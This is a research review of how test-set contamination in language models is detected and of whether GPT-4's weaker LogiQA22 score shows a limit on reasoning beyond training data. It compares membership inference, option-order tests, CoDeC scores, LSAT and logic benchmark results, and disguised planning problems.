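Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used this test on six models with 513 questions from MMLU. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, reproduced the missing option exactly 15.6% of the time and got at least half of its words right 37.6% of the time. The researchers also removed one long word from each question, which GPT-4o restored 62.1% of the time. They counted a question as contaminated if the model either got at least half of the missing option's words right or restored the removed word. On average, 72.5% of the questions met this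 standard across the six models.

That figure is almost certainly too high, because the researchers assume that a model without prior exposure would almost never restore the missing word, as if it had to pick from the whole dictionary. But anyone who knows biology can complete "Chloroplasts are where plants carry out ___". Wrong options can be predictable too. If three options read "true, true", "true, false" and "false, true", the fourth must be "false, false".

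DeepSeek R1's results look like a scoring problem. The model never reproduced an option or a missing word exactly, yet it passed the partial test 76.6% of the time. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as a special form of memorisation. A simpler reading is that R1 wrote long explanations that happened to contain many of the right words, but the scoring program could not parse them as answers. In a related experiment, R1 scored only 29% on ordinary MMLU questions, barely above chance, which also suggests that the program failed to parse its answers.

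If a model exactly reproduced a long and unusual wrong option, that would still be good evidence that it had seen the question in training. Interpreting the percentages requires a control, such as newly written questions of the same type, to show how often models can guess an option they haven't seen.

### Why a high probability does not prove training

Researchers with access to token probabilities can check whether a test question is unusually predictable for a model. They usually measure this by the loss, which is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each one. Using such figures to decide whether a particular text was in the training data is called membership inference.

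The main difficulty with tests based on a model's probabilities is finding the right comparison. Suppose GPT-4 assigned much higher probabilities to the questions in LogiQA 2.0 than to those in LogiQA22. To conclude that it had trained on the older questions, a researcher would need to know what probabilities the same model would have assigned them without that training, and nobody outside OpenAI can train such a model.

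Text from after the cutoff is a poor substitute, because it differs in other ways. The 2022 questions may mention recent events or have a different translation style, and either could make them less predictable. Without a sound comparison, no one can work out how often the test would give a false positive, so a positive result cannot prove that the model trained on a given text.

*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2025) reviews 50 articles on detection and tests three common assumptions behind membership inference. Methods based on these assumptions could do about as badly as random guessing on data used in pre-training. The researchers suggest that large models may learn the general patterns of their training data without memorising individual items.

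In *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, Mathis (2025) reached a similar result for mathematics problems. None of the techniques he tried reliably separated contaminated problems from clean ones, and combining the techniques helped little. He suspects they work better when a model has been deliberately fine-tuned on a test, since chance exposure during pre-training leaves weaker traces.

Some kinds of evidence avoid the problem. Wei and colleagues propose that developers plant randomly chosen questions in the training data. Because the choice is random, the planted questions do not differ systematically from those left out. And if a model reproduces a long question with its options and misprints, it is so unlikely to have done so by chance that no precise comparison is needed.

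### A preference for the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) describes another way to detect contamination without access to the training data. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model should not assign that order a higher probability than any other unless it was trained on the file, in which case it may have memorised which question follows which.

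The test depends on a property called exchangeability. For questions x₁ to xₙ, it means that

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x_π(1), x_π(2), …, x_π(n))

for every reordering π. In other words, the process that produced the dataset could equally well have produced the questions in any order.

To run the test in its basic form, a researcher joins the questions into one long text in the published order and records the probability that the model gives to it. The researcher then repeats this for many random orders. If the model has not seen the dataset, the published order is just one more random order, and its rank among them is a matter of luck. With m shuffled versions, of which b are at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is

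p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

If none of 99 shuffled versions is as probable as the published order, the p-value is 1/100, so a model with no exposure would produce such a result at most 1% of the time. If 3 of the 99 are at least as probable, the p-value is 4/100. Reaching 0.001, the level that Ahuja and colleagues chose, requires at least 999 shuffles.

Ahuja and colleagues applied this test to versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters. All three assigned significantly higher probability to the published order of several datasets, including PAWS-X, than to other orders. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) extended the test to newer models and again found widespread contamination. The test is called black-box because it needs neither the weights nor the training data. It does need the probabilities a model assigns to the text in the prompt, so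 Ahuja and colleagues could not use it on GPT-4.

A dataset whose order is not arbitrary would produce false alarms. In AR-LSAT, for example, several questions can share a passage. If the file keeps them together, almost any language model will find the published order more probable than a random one, because each passage makes the next question about it easier to predict. A researcher could shuffle whole groups instead of single questions, but there are only 40 groups to reorder.

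The test can also miss contamination. If GPT-4 learned LogiQA questions from exam websites and practice books, they would have appeared in its training data in a different order from the dataset's. GPT-4 would then not favor the published order over any other, even if it had memorized every answer.

### Examples that lower the model's confidence

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduced CoDeC, which measures how the probability a model assigns to a test item changes when other items from the same dataset precede it. If the dataset is unfamiliar, the added items give the model information about it and should make the test item more probable. If the model has already memorised the test item, they add little and may disrupt its recall.

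For each item x, CoDeC calculates Δ(x), the log-probability of x after the added items minus its log-probability alone. The contamination score is the percentage of items for which Δ(x) is negative. The CoDeC paper reports that the method separates training data from unseen datasets almost perfectly.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) used CoDeC to test for contamination in the datasets for a study of reasoning. The table gives some of the scores in per cent.

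| Model | MATH | GSM8K | GSM8K+ | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 14.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.9 | 28.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.2 | 34.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.3 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Falcon3 3B | 70.8 | 78.1 | 0.0 | 31.1 |

Pythia is a useful control because its training data are older than both MATH and GSM8K. It still scores 14.9% on MATH, so a score of that size does not indicate contamination. The much higher scores of most newer models are stronger evidence of contamination, although those models differ from Pythia in many other ways.

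GSM8K+ exposes a different weakness, which is that a score near zero can't show that the underlying problems are new to a model. Senatorov and colleagues made the dataset by keeping the word problems of GSM8K but changing the meanings of the plus, minus, times and divide signs, and stating the new meanings in each prompt. All five models score zero on it, including Falcon3, which scores 78.1% on the original, even though any model that had memorised the original problems would have seen most of this text before. The added examples probably helped so much with the unfamiliar format that they hid any trace of memory.

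Of these datasets, ProofWriter, in which models must judge whether statements follow from a set of facts and rules, most resembles a logic test. Only Falcon3 shows clear signs of having been trained on it. No one can calculate these contamination scores for GPT-4 from its written answers alone.

### Comparing scores on old and new tests

Researchers who have only a model's scores can compare its results on tests from before and after its training cutoff, as Li and Flanigan did. The comparison between LogiQA 2.0 and LogiQA22 has the same design and weakness, which is that the newer test may be harder.

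A freshly written replica of the test is meant to solve this. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote one for GSM8K, called GSM1k, reasoning that a model with real skill should do equally well on both. But the new ImageNet test showed that even a careful replica can differ in difficulty without its makers noticing.

ConStat compares a model's results with a statistical baseline instead of searching for matching text. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, counts it among the most useful methods in practice because rewording a leaked question does not easily defeat it. The survey adds that such baselines introduce their own assumptions.

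The earlier comparison between GPT-4's drop on LogiQA22 and RoBERTa's is a crude version of this idea.

### How far the methods agree

Different tests can give opposite results for the same dataset. Uppadhyay and colleagues compared earlier findings with those of STAMP, a method that checks whether a model handles original items better than paraphrases. For the translation benchmark Flores, earlier studies had flagged all seven models they examined as contaminated, while STAMP flagged only 1.2% of model-language pairs. The models and methods both differed, so it isn't clear which result is closer to the truth.

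In 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of contamination. According to Landgrebe and Smith's summary, the review found no method that is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. Landgrebe and Smith cite the review in an essay arguing that human-level general AI is impossible, but they acknowledge that contaminated benchmarks do not prove their case. A compromised test does not establish that a model has an ability, but the model may still have it.

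*EvalSafetyGap* concludes that "no contamination detected" applies only to the method the researchers used and the access they had, and is not evidence that the training data were clean.

### What is missing for GPT-4 on LogiQA and ReClor

None of these studies ran a completion test, a paraphrase quiz or a masked-option test on GPT-4 with LogiQA or ReClor. Neither benchmark is among the 22 in *MEGAVERSE*. The evidence about contamination for these two benchmarks comes from altered questions, chiefly those whose options Bao and colleagues shuffled or replaced, and from comparing scores on old and new questions.

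A paraphrase quiz could use LogiQA22 as its control. GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen those questions in training, so its results on them would show how often it picks the original wording over the paraphrases for other reasons. If it picked the original much more often for LogiQA 2.0 questions, that would suggest it had seen them in training. With 500 questions from each set, a difference of about 6 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers should run the quiz in Chinese as well as English, because the Chinese originals had been online for longer.

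Researchers could also test GPT-4's exposure to LogiQA without machine paraphrases, because many of the questions have two English versions by human translators. One version was online in 2020, and the other was written after GPT-4's main training data end. Researchers could ask GPT-4 to choose between them. If it preferred the earlier version and a model trained before 2020 did not, that would be a sign of exposure.

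The masked-option test needs hardly any preparation for ReClor, because the dataset already omits one wrong option from each original exam question. If GPT-4 could supply the missing wording, it must have learned it from a copy of the exam rather than from ReClor. Failure would not rule out that it had seen the ReClor version.

All of these tests would have to use the version of GPT-4 from March 2023, because entering test questions into a model can expose them to later versions. *TRUCE* (2024) cites a review in which 42% of the articles examined may have leaked benchmark data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through services that did not rule out training on it. The data came to about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. Liu and colleagues typed more than a hundred LogiQA22 questions into OpenAI's chat website in 2023, so later models may have been trained on some of them even if their training data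 did not include the published dataset.

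## Repeating the comparison with later models and later exams

In April 2023, GPT-4 scored lower on LogiQA22 than on LogiQA 2.0. Researchers have since tested newer models, most of them reasoning models, on the same two sets, on a law school exam from 2025, and on logic problems written in 2026.

### The same question sets in 2025

For the 2025 update of *GLoRE*, Liu and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with GPT-4's API scores from April 2023 for comparison.

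| Test set | GPT-4 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | 72.25 | 85.70 |
| LogiQA22 | 58.49 | 86.30 |
| ReClor | 87.20 | 93.76 |
| AR-LSAT | 33.48 | 92.35 |

QwQ-32B did as well on the 2022 questions as on the older ones. It scored 0.6 points higher on LogiQA22, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. None of the four scores matches a whole number of correct answers, so they may be averages over several runs or exclude unusable answers. Neither practice would hide a drop as large as GPT-4's. The gain on AR-LSAT is less certain, because the same team also published a GPT-4 score of 73.12% on that set.

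This result complicates the idea that the 2022 questions are simply harder. GPT-4 and RoBERTa both lost a little over 0.6 in log-odds between the two sets. An equal loss would have left QwQ-32B with about 76% on LogiQA22, 10 points below its actual score. One possible explanation is that LogiQA22 has more questions that depend on "if", "only if" and "either/or". These may be harder than the older questions for a model that answers at once, but not for one that works through the conditions in writing. Another possibility is that QwQ-32B had trained on LogiQA22.

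Liu and colleagues present the score as a sign of robustness and do not consider the second possibility. They take GPT-4's lower score on LogiQA22 as evidence that it had seen little of the newer material, which they say reduces concern about leakage. That is reasonable for GPT-4 and LogiQA22, but it doesn't reduce concern about leakage of LogiQA 2.0, and it doesn't apply to a model trained two years later.

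### How LogiQA22 stopped being a new test

LogiQA22's Chinese originals have probably been online since 2022, and the English version with its answers since 2023. QwQ-32B's stated knowledge cutoff is November 2024, so both versions had more than a year to enter its training data.

Developers may also have trained on the new questions because a loading script labels them as training data. The script, called *LogiQA dataset*, is hosted on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. One of its settings downloads a file named "logiqa_ood", which matches the 2023 study's name for LogiQA22, and labels it "train". The same setting labels a file of ordinary LogiQA questions "test". Developers who followed these labels, as they normally do, would train on the new questions and test on the old ones. There is no evidence that Alibaba used this file.

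*From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning on datasets like LogiQA as common practice for teaching models to reason. A true repeat of the 2023 comparison would therefore need questions from civil service exams held after the model being tested was released.

### The LSAT of April 2025

The LSAT offers a cleaner comparison. For *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Bonmu Ku gave eight reasoning models the 77 questions of the April 2025 exam and 1,037 questions from ten older tests. Both sets contain argument questions and reading comprehension, but no logic games like those in AR-LSAT. Each question has five options, and Ku asked the questions one at a time. The table shows percentage accuracy with a minimal prompt.

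| Model | Stated cutoff | April 2025 exam | Older exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | March 2025 | 98.7 | 97.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 96.1 | 98.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2024 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2024 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| QwQ-32B | November 2024 | 92.2 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | July 2024 | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | December 2023 | 53.2 | 63.2 |

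The first six models averaged 97.4% on the new exam and 97.2% on the older ones. A difference in difficulty is less of a worry here than with LogiQA22, because the LSAT's makers try to keep every exam equally hard and adjust the scoring for any remaining differences. GPT-4 had scored 163 on the LSAT's 120-to-180 scale. GPT-5 missed one question on the April 2025 exam, which still earns 180.

The new exam has only 77 questions, so scores on it are imprecise. GPT-5's 76 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 93% to almost 100%. Exposure to the older exams could therefore have raised scores on those exams by a few points without a detectable difference in the comparison.

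Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly with the minimal prompt. DeepSeek-R1 did the same with two other prompts, one that cast it as an expert LSAT teacher and one that asked for only the letter of the answer. A perfect score depends partly on luck, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 96.1% when asked for only the letter. If the five strongest models were exactly as accurate on the new exam as on the older ones, their 15 runs (three per model) would include three or four perfect scores on average, and they included three.

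### Could the models have seen the 2025 exam?

Ku says the April 2025 exam carries no contamination risk because every model's stated cutoff is earlier. That claim is too strong, since training data can include material from after the cutoff, as GPT-4's did. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking in November, so later stages of their training could have included its questions.

This objection doesn't apply to QwQ-32B. Alibaba released it in March 2025, a month before the exam, as a downloadable file that does not change. It still got 71 of the 77 questions right. DeepSeek-R1 first came out in January 2025, but DeepSeek updated it that May, so the release date rules out the objection only for the original version.

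Ku also argues that a model that had memorised the older exams would do better on them than on the new one. Ku says the gap is at most 2.5 points in either direction for the six strongest models, although Kimi K2 Thinking's is 2.8. A model could score equally on both sets of questions because it had seen neither or because it had seen both. The argument therefore supports the claim only if the new exam was unseen, which is most certain for QwQ-32B.

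Even an unseen LSAT is a familiar kind of test, because decades of past exams are available. Testing a model on the April 2025 exam can show that it is not repeating memorized answers, but not how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of question.

### Shuffled options, less thinking and smaller models

Ku also shuffled the options on the older exams. None of the six strongest models' scores changed by more than 0.3 points. GPT-5 was right in one order and wrong in the other on 5 of the 1,037 questions. As with GPT-4 on ReClor, shuffling tests only for memorized answer letters, not memorized wording.

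Two of the models let users switch off the thinking phase. The table gives the effect in per cent correct.

| Model and exam | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, April 2025 | 98.7 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5, older exams | 98.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, April 2025 | 98.7 | 90.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, older exams | 97.9 | 95.4 |

The thinking phase clearly helped, and for Claude Opus 4 on the older exams the gain came almost entirely from argument questions. But both models scored above 90% without it, so it probably accounts for only part of the progress since GPT-4. The comparison may also understate how much reasoning helps, since a model with thinking switched off can still reason in its visible answer.

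When run without thinking, both models did better on the older exams than on the new one. Memory could produce this pattern, because a model that has memorized an answer doesn't have to work it out. The larger difference, 4.5 points for Claude Opus 4, has a margin of error of more than 6 points, so it may well be due to chance. Repeating the test with several recent exams would be a cheap way to check.

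Ku also asked every question five times and concluded that the best models' errors are deterministic, meaning that the models give the same wrong answer each time. GPT-5's results on the older exams don't fit this. Its first answers were 97.3% correct and its most common answers were 99.0% correct, so using the most common answer fixed 18 of about 28 errors. Most of its mistakes were therefore on questions that it usually answered correctly.

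Writing a long chain of thought is not enough for a high score. The two small models in the study were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, a process called distillation, and have roughly a hundredth of its parameters. They reason at length in the same format but scored only between 53% and 63%. In one example, an argument about early paper money in Massachusetts assumes that the playing cards used as money were made of paper. DeepSeek-R1 identified this assumption, but the distilled 7B model chose the option that playing cards were not available before 1690, which the argument doesn't need to assume.

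The 8B model scored 10 points lower on the new exam than on the older ones. Ku reasonably treats this gap as noise rather than a sign of contamination, because the model's score on the new exam ranged from 53% to 70% depending on the prompt.

### Exam questions that models still get wrong

The LogiEval benchmark covers a wider range of exams. In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested seven models on its 6,235 questions, 1,354 of which require the model to analyse an argument. Accuracy on the argument questions ranged from 81.20% for DeepSeek R1 to 89.90% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 85.2% for human test-takers.

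LogiQA22 also has 1,354 questions, so the two sets may be the same. Questions in both have four options, and QwQ-32B's scores are similar, at 88.19% here and 86.30% on LogiQA22. But LogiEval keeps each exam in its original language, while the LogiQA22 questions given to GPT-4 were in English, and Liu and colleagues mention no connection. If the questions are the same, all seven models beat GPT-4's score of 58.49% by more than 20 points, though they may have been trained on those questions.

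The models did much worse on syllogisms, which ask what follows from statements such as "all clerks are members" and "some members are voters". Scores ranged from 51.86% for Grok 3 to 73.46% for QwQ-32B. Even the lowest scores were above the 20% expected from random guessing on questions with five options, although Liu and colleagues call them near random.

Some of these errors may come from a difference in conventions rather than faulty logic. Traditional logic allows the step from "all clerks are members" to "some clerks are members", but modern logic doesn't, because there might be no clerks. A model that follows one convention will lose marks on an exam that follows the other. Someone could check this by sorting the errors by whether the two conventions give different answers.

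### What a score on a hard subset means

Liu and colleagues built a harder version of the benchmark, LogiEval-Hard, by giving each question three times to a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and keeping the 1,617 questions it got wrong in most attempts. Their introduction gives 37.97% as the average score of all models on this subset, but the results table shows that this is the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking alone.

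Gemini scored 80.77% on the full benchmark. From the published figures, it must have scored about 96% on the questions left out of the hard subset. Liu and colleagues take its lower score on the hard subset as evidence of fundamental bottlenecks in reasoning. Their way of selecting that subset would lower the score somewhat even without such bottlenecks, because it also picks up questions with wrong official answers.

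Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, and every model misses those. The model used for selection gets 80% of the other 950 right, so it misses 190 of them, and the selected set has 240 questions. A second model gets 90% of those 950 right, and its errors are independent of the first model's. It scores 85.5% on the whole benchmark but gets only 171 of the 240 selected questions right, or 71%. Its score falls by more than 14 points even though the two models share no weakness in reasoning.

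In practice, models also tend to struggle with the same sound questions, which lowers the score further. The mix of question types suggests that wrong official answers are part of the problem, since 982 of the 1,617 hard questions are on textual entailment, where the official answers are often open to dispute. Gemini scored 28% on the hard entailment questions and 16% on the 100 hard syllogisms, but 65% on the hard argument questions. To separate difficult questions from faulty ones, people trained in logic would have to answer a sample of the subset without seeing the official answers.

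Some of the other evidence for shared failures is inconsistent. Liu and colleagues write that all seven models missed 18.3% of the questions in LogiEval. Their scores by question type imply at most about 14.5%, because the questions of a given type that every model missed can't outnumber those the best model missed. They also report that Gemini failed 82.3% of the questions the small model had failed, but its score of 38% on those questions implies that it failed 62%.

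### Combining the options into new questions

The 2026 study with Weng used 6,235 exam questions, apparently the same ones as before. According to Liu and colleagues, twelve newer models scored between 78.5% and 83.0%. Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" lowered no score by more than 2.5 points, whereas a similar change had cut GPT-4's score on ReClor from 87% to 15%.

These figures need checking. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.06%, exactly what Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model, scored in the 2025 study. Ten of the other eleven scores end in .00 or .50, which is very unlikely for a test of 6,235 questions. If the figures are roughly right, scores barely rose despite a year of progress, and faulty answers in the benchmark could be one reason.

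The researchers then turned 539 questions into a new format whose options combine several of the original ones. In the bus question, the four original options become statements I to IV, of which II is correct. New options might be "I or II", "neither III nor IV" and "only I", and the model must choose every option that is true. The twelve models scored between 5% and 38% on these questions, while 30 graduate volunteers averaged 79.5%.

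The scoring treats every wrong option as a false statement, which isn't always justified. Statement IV, that the number 9 stops at the station, is a wrong answer because the passage doesn't mention the station, but it may still be true. A careful model could therefore reject "neither III nor IV" and lose the mark. The volunteers evidently understood what the researchers wanted, so this can't fully explain the models' low scores.

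The comparison with people is also uneven, because the volunteers answered a fixed set of 30 questions while each model took an adaptive test, in which a program picks the next question to suit the ability shown so far. The models' percentages therefore come from different questions. A fair comparison would give everyone the same questions.

### Logic problems written in 2026

New problems avoid the doubts about old exams. For *HyperLogic*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 228 Chinese logic problems from students who had taken logic courses. AI agents rewrote these into 195 longer items, each with several questions about one situation, and then into 100 very hard ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, counting an item as correct only if the model gets every question in it right.

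| Model | Student problems | Longer items, per question | Longer items, per item | Hardest, no tools | Hardest, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.8 | 92.6 | 77.6 | 13.7 | 40.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5 | 88.9 | 74.2 | 15.6 | 55.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.6 | 81.6 | 57.9 | 4.0 | 41.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 87.0 | 82.9 | 52.5 | 12.0 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.9 | 81.2 | 51.8 | 9.3 | 26.0 |
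| GLM-5.3 | 87.3 | 67.2 | 45.6 | 3.0 | 20.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 85.8 | 73.2 | 44.6 | 5.0 | 26.0 |

All seven models did well on the students' problems, which can't have been in their training data if the students really invented them. For the two best models, the sharp drop on the longer items comes from the scoring rule, which counts an item as right only if the model answers every question in it correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the individual questions in these items slightly more accurately than it had answered the students' problems. With an average of 4.7 questions per item, a model that is right 92.6% of the time would get about 70% of items completely right if its errors were independent.

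The weaker models did lose accuracy on individual questions. Some of GLM-5.3's loss came from reaching its output limit without a usable answer, which happened in 99 of 585 attempts. For every model, at least half the errors came from listing or counting the possible cases wrongly, and most models missed valid cases more often than they added invalid ones. Misread rules accounted for 12% to 26% of errors.

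The design may favour the two leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because they translated each problem into the formal version from which solver programs calculated the official answer. If both models misread a sentence in the same way, the official answer could contain their mistake. A human expert reviewed the translations to catch such errors.

On the hardest items, which average 8,700 Chinese characters, no model got more than 16% right without tools. Letting the models write and run code raised every score, to as much as 55.7%. These problems have too many possible combinations to work through in text, so a low score without code partly reflects difficulty keeping track of them.

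Zhang and colleagues also ran three models on samples of 200 questions from older benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on ZebraLogic's grid puzzles and 80.5% on DivLogicEval, where GPT-4 had scored 32.2% on the full test. Both benchmarks were already public. On FOLIO, another logic benchmark, the three models scored between 84.5% and 86.0%. An audit had found errors in 42.5% of FOLIO's translations into formal logic, so some of the models' apparent errors may come from mistakes in the benchmark.

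To slow this ageing, Fudan University's language research lab kept about a fifth of the items secret when its LLMEval project published LLMEval-Logic, a related Chinese benchmark, in 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores on the full set, including the secret items, with 74.0% on the basic problems and 37.5% on the harder items, which again require several correct answers each. It answered 76.0% of the individual questions within the harder items correctly.

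Even secret questions can leak to developers when a lab tests commercial models on them. A lab can compare later models' scores on the secret and published questions. If the models' advantage on the published questions grew, that would suggest that those questions had entered the training data.

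## Whether the drop shows a limit on generalising beyond training data

People draw three conclusions from GPT-4's lower score on LogiQA22. The weakest is that GPT-4 had memorised answers to some of the older questions. Another is that it had learned patterns that work on a particular benchmark but help much less elsewhere. The strongest is that language models cannot reason beyond their training data, no matter how they are trained. Writers often conflate these claims, although a result that supports one can count against another.

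### What each claim predicts

The table gives the predictions of each claim in its pure form.

| Claim | Fresh questions from the same exam | Altered versions of known questions | Related benchmarks | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Chance level, 25% | A large fall once the changes block recall | Chance level, unless those questions leaked too | The same fall on any test newer than their data |
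| Benchmark style | Little or no fall | Little fall if the style stays the same | Clearly lower scores | Large gains on popular benchmarks, uneven gains elsewhere |
| Limit in principle | A fall wherever familiar patterns don't give the answer | A fall wherever familiar patterns don't give the answer | The same | The same failures, whatever the training |

GPT-4's results don't fit any row well. It scored 58% on LogiQA22, far above chance but well below its 72% on the older LogiQA 2.0. Shuffling the options of ReClor questions lowered its score by only about 3 points. The claim about benchmark style doesn't easily explain the drop on LogiQA22, because both LogiQA sets come from the same exam and have the same format. It can explain the drop only if "style" includes things that changed between the two sets, such as the mix of reasoning types or the translators' habits.

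The claim that models can't generalise beyond their training data is the hardest to test, because "beyond" can mean several things and the claim needs to specify how far. A new exam question is beyond the data in the sense that its exact text is absent. A new kind of puzzle is further away, and a theorem that nobody has proved is further still.

### From a lower score to a limit

Few people write out the argument from GPT-4's drop to a general limit. In full, it would go roughly like this:

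1. GPT-4 scored lower on LogiQA22 than on LogiQA 2.0.
2. The LogiQA22 questions were no harder for a test-taker who had seen neither set.
3. So GPT-4 did better on the older questions because it had trained on them or on close equivalents.
4. A model that benefits from its training data in this way is retrieving answers and not reasoning.
5. What is true of GPT-4 is true of all language models, however their developers train them.
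6. So language models cannot reason beyond their training data.

Premise 1 is true, and chance can't explain the drop. Premise 2 is doubtful, because RoBERTa's score fell as much as GPT-4's, and step 3 doesn't follow without premise 2. GPT-4 may still have seen some of the older questions.

Premise 4 fails even if we accept the premises before it. If GPT-4 could only recall answers or guess, it would have had to recall the answers to 63% of LogiQA 2.0 to score 72.25%. If it had no LogiQA22 answers to recall, it should have scored 25% on that test, give or take 2 points. To reach its actual score of 58.49%, it would have had to recall the answers to about 45% of the 2022 questions, which is implausible for a model whose main training data end in September 2021.

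A mixture of recall and some other ability fits the scores much better. If the older and newer questions were equally hard and GPT-4 got every remembered question right, remembering a third of the older ones would explain the whole drop. It would have answered the rest as well as it answered the new ones. So even on these assumptions, which attribute the whole drop to contamination, most of GPT-4's correct answers on LogiQA 2.0 don't depend on having seen the question.

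GPT-4's 58% on LogiQA22 rules out pure recall, but it doesn't show that the model was reasoning, because a model can also beat chance by noticing which options sound right. RoBERTa, which had trained on thousands of such questions, reached only 33% on the same test, so the patterns a small model can pick up help little there. A far larger model could pick up subtler ones, so the claim about benchmark style remains open.

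### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati (2024), the best-known sceptic, describes language models as doing "universal approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*. Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone put into it, a language model rebuilds a text word by word from probabilities, so it mixes pieces of many documents and has trouble memorising any one of them completely. He thinks this explains both why the output can look original and why it is often wrong. Spiesberger and colleagues state the view more precisely as the claim that some outputs are combinations of nearby training documents, weighted by similarity.

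The 58% score doesn't rule out this version. A model that retrieves approximately should do worse as questions differ more from its training data, but it shouldn't drop to chance just because a question is new.

Kambhampati compares testing a language model to a job interview. Candidates who were asked why manhole covers are round once had to think about it. Now the question mostly shows whether they have studied lists of interview questions, and a language model has been trained on more of these lists than any person could study. He doesn't dismiss spotting patterns, which he says people use in mathematics too, but he reserves the word "reasoning" for a system that can also establish from first principles that its hunch is correct.

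That is a demanding standard, and a multiple-choice score can't show whether a model meets it. The drop on LogiQA22 is therefore less important to his case than it first appears, because by this standard GPT-4 might not have been reasoning even if it had scored 72% on both sets.

### Planning problems in disguise

Kambhampati's own evidence comes from planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. In Blocksworld, the standard example, a solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. His group disguised the problems by giving the actions and relations unrelated names, so that putting one block on another might become making one object "crave" another. The logic stays the same, so planning programs, which only manipulate symbols, aren't affected.

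*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports results for 600 problems with three to five blocks. Without a solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of them (35%), but only one of the disguised versions. With one example, it solved 206 of the original problems and 26 of the disguised ones.

Guessing almost never produces a valid plan, so a collapse in performance is easier to see here than on a test with four options. The researchers also told GPT-4 which original name each disguised name replaced. A solver that could translate the names back should then have done about as well as on the ordinary problems. GPT-4 was good at translation, but it solved only 10% of the disguised problems. This is better evidence than the LogiQA scores that GPT-4 depended on familiar wording, and it suggests that its planning in 2023 was close to what Kambhampati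 describes.

The same article reports the first improvement, by OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The researchers worried that their disguise might have leaked into the training data, so they made a new one from random strings and rewrote the prompt in a formal language. The model solved 37.3% of these problems, where earlier models had solved none. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger, undisguised problems. When a goal was impossible, it recognised this in 27% of cases and produced a full but useless plan in 54%. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore called older models approximate retrievers and o1 an approximate reasoner.

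Most of these criticisms no longer apply to newer models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with a validation program. They tested each task with normal names and with random strings in their place. The table shows how many tasks each solver completed.

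| Solver | Normal names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

In the right-hand column, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three tasks of the best planning program, although it used vastly more computing power. If models could not in principle generalise beyond their training data, scores there should have stayed near zero. GPT-5 still solved a quarter fewer tasks when their wording was disguised, so the dependence on wording has shrunk but not disappeared.

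Corrêa and colleagues raise a possible objection to their own result, that Gemini kept its score up by recognising domains despite the random strings. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, for instance identifying Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, but never recognised the other four. The disguise lowered its score by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition were keeping its score up, the fall should have been much larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

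### Can better training count against the limit?

Kambhampati has since updated his view. In *Position* (2025), he, Valmeekam and colleagues call it "beyond dispute" that models solve problems better when they write out intermediate text. They attribute the improvement to training in which developers generate many artificial problems, have the model attempt them, check the final answers with a separate program, and adjust the model to favour attempts that ended correctly. On this account, training builds the checking program's verdicts into the model. The intermediate text need not be a logical derivation of the answer, even when it looks like one, because training usually rewards only the answer.

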